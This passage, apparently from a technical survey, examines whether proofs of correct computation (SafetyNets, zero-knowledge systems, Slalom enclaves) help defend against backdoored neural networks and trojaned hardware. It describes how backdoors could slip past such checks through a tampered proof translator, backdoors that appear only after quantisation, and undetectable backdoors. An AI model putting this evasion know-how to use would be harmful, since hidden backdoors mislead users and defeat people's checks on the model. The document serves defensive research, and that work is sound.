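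Ghodsi and colleagues say that SafetyNets can't catch mistakes that come from the model itself. If the model has learned to classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, a chip that computes correctly will produce that answer along with a valid proof. Xia and colleagues describe a related attack, in which a provider chooses weights that make a large network behave like a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the provider did run the network it committed to.

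Zero-knowledge systems also need software to translate the model into the equations that the proof covers. A tampered translator could add a backdoor to those equations, much as ImpNet's compiler added one to a program, and the chip would produce a valid proof that it had computed them correctly. The translator is therefore part of the trusted computing base. Several parties could run it independently and compare the results, as with reproducible builds.

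The verifier and everything that connects it to the outside world must be trustworthy. The verifier must receive the image directly from the camera, because a chip that resized the image first could add a trigger or remove a real stop sign. It also needs random numbers that the untrusted chip can't predict. It must control the output too, since a check has no effect if the chip can send its answer straight to the brakes.

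A correct proof can still arrive too late to be useful. zkPyTorch needs 2.2 seconds to prove one VGG-16 result, and a car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 31 metres in that time. Slalom's enclave avoids this problem by finishing its checks before it releases an answer, which adds some delay. Delayed proofs suit decisions that can wait, such as bank transfers, and investigations after an accident.

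The device also needs a safe fallback when a check fails. Wahby and colleagues mention a kill switch, but shutting down the vision system of a moving car could itself cause an accident, and an attacker who knows the trigger could force a shutdown with a sticker. A slower trusted processor that can take over would be safer, although it may have to run a simpler model.

Finally, a proof verifies only the chip's output, so it would not detect a trojan that leaks the weights or the user's data through the chip's power use.

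### Which model scans become useful again

If a trusted verifier checks every answer before anyone uses it, the function scanned on a separate computer is the same one that produces the answers. The results of Neural Cleanse, MNTD and weight analysis therefore apply to those answers. Even for HAMLOCK's altered file, a clean verdict would be correct if the device could return only the outputs the file describes.

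The defender has to scan the exact model that the verifier uses, including its integer weights and any changed non-linear functions. Otherwise, a backdoor that appears only after quantisation would pass both the scan and the proof. Pandey and Ye's tests suggested that integer models may be harder to scan, but exact integer arithmetic removes the small rounding differences that some compiler and GPU backdoors depend on.

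Sanitisation benefits in the same way. If the defender fine-tunes the model on a trusted computer and then makes a new commitment or new check values, the device will fail the check if it goes back to the old weights. Proofs can also cover fine-tuning on an untrusted machine, but they are slow. Xia and colleagues list a system, VeriLoRA, that needs 122 to 249 seconds per training step for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

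These proofs protect input detectors from false readings. STRIP's scores can be trusted if the verifier checks the computation on every blended image as well as on the original, which multiplies the work. Slalom's enclave already holds checked copies of the activations that TED needs. A zero-knowledge proof normally hides them, so the provider would have to either run TED itself and prove the result, or reveal the activations. IBD-PSC needs a separate commitment or set of check values for each rescaled copy of the model.

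Proving that a chip computed correctly does not make any of these defences more accurate than it was on trusted hardware. A chip that correctly ran a model with one of Goldwasser and colleagues' undetectable backdoors would pass every check.
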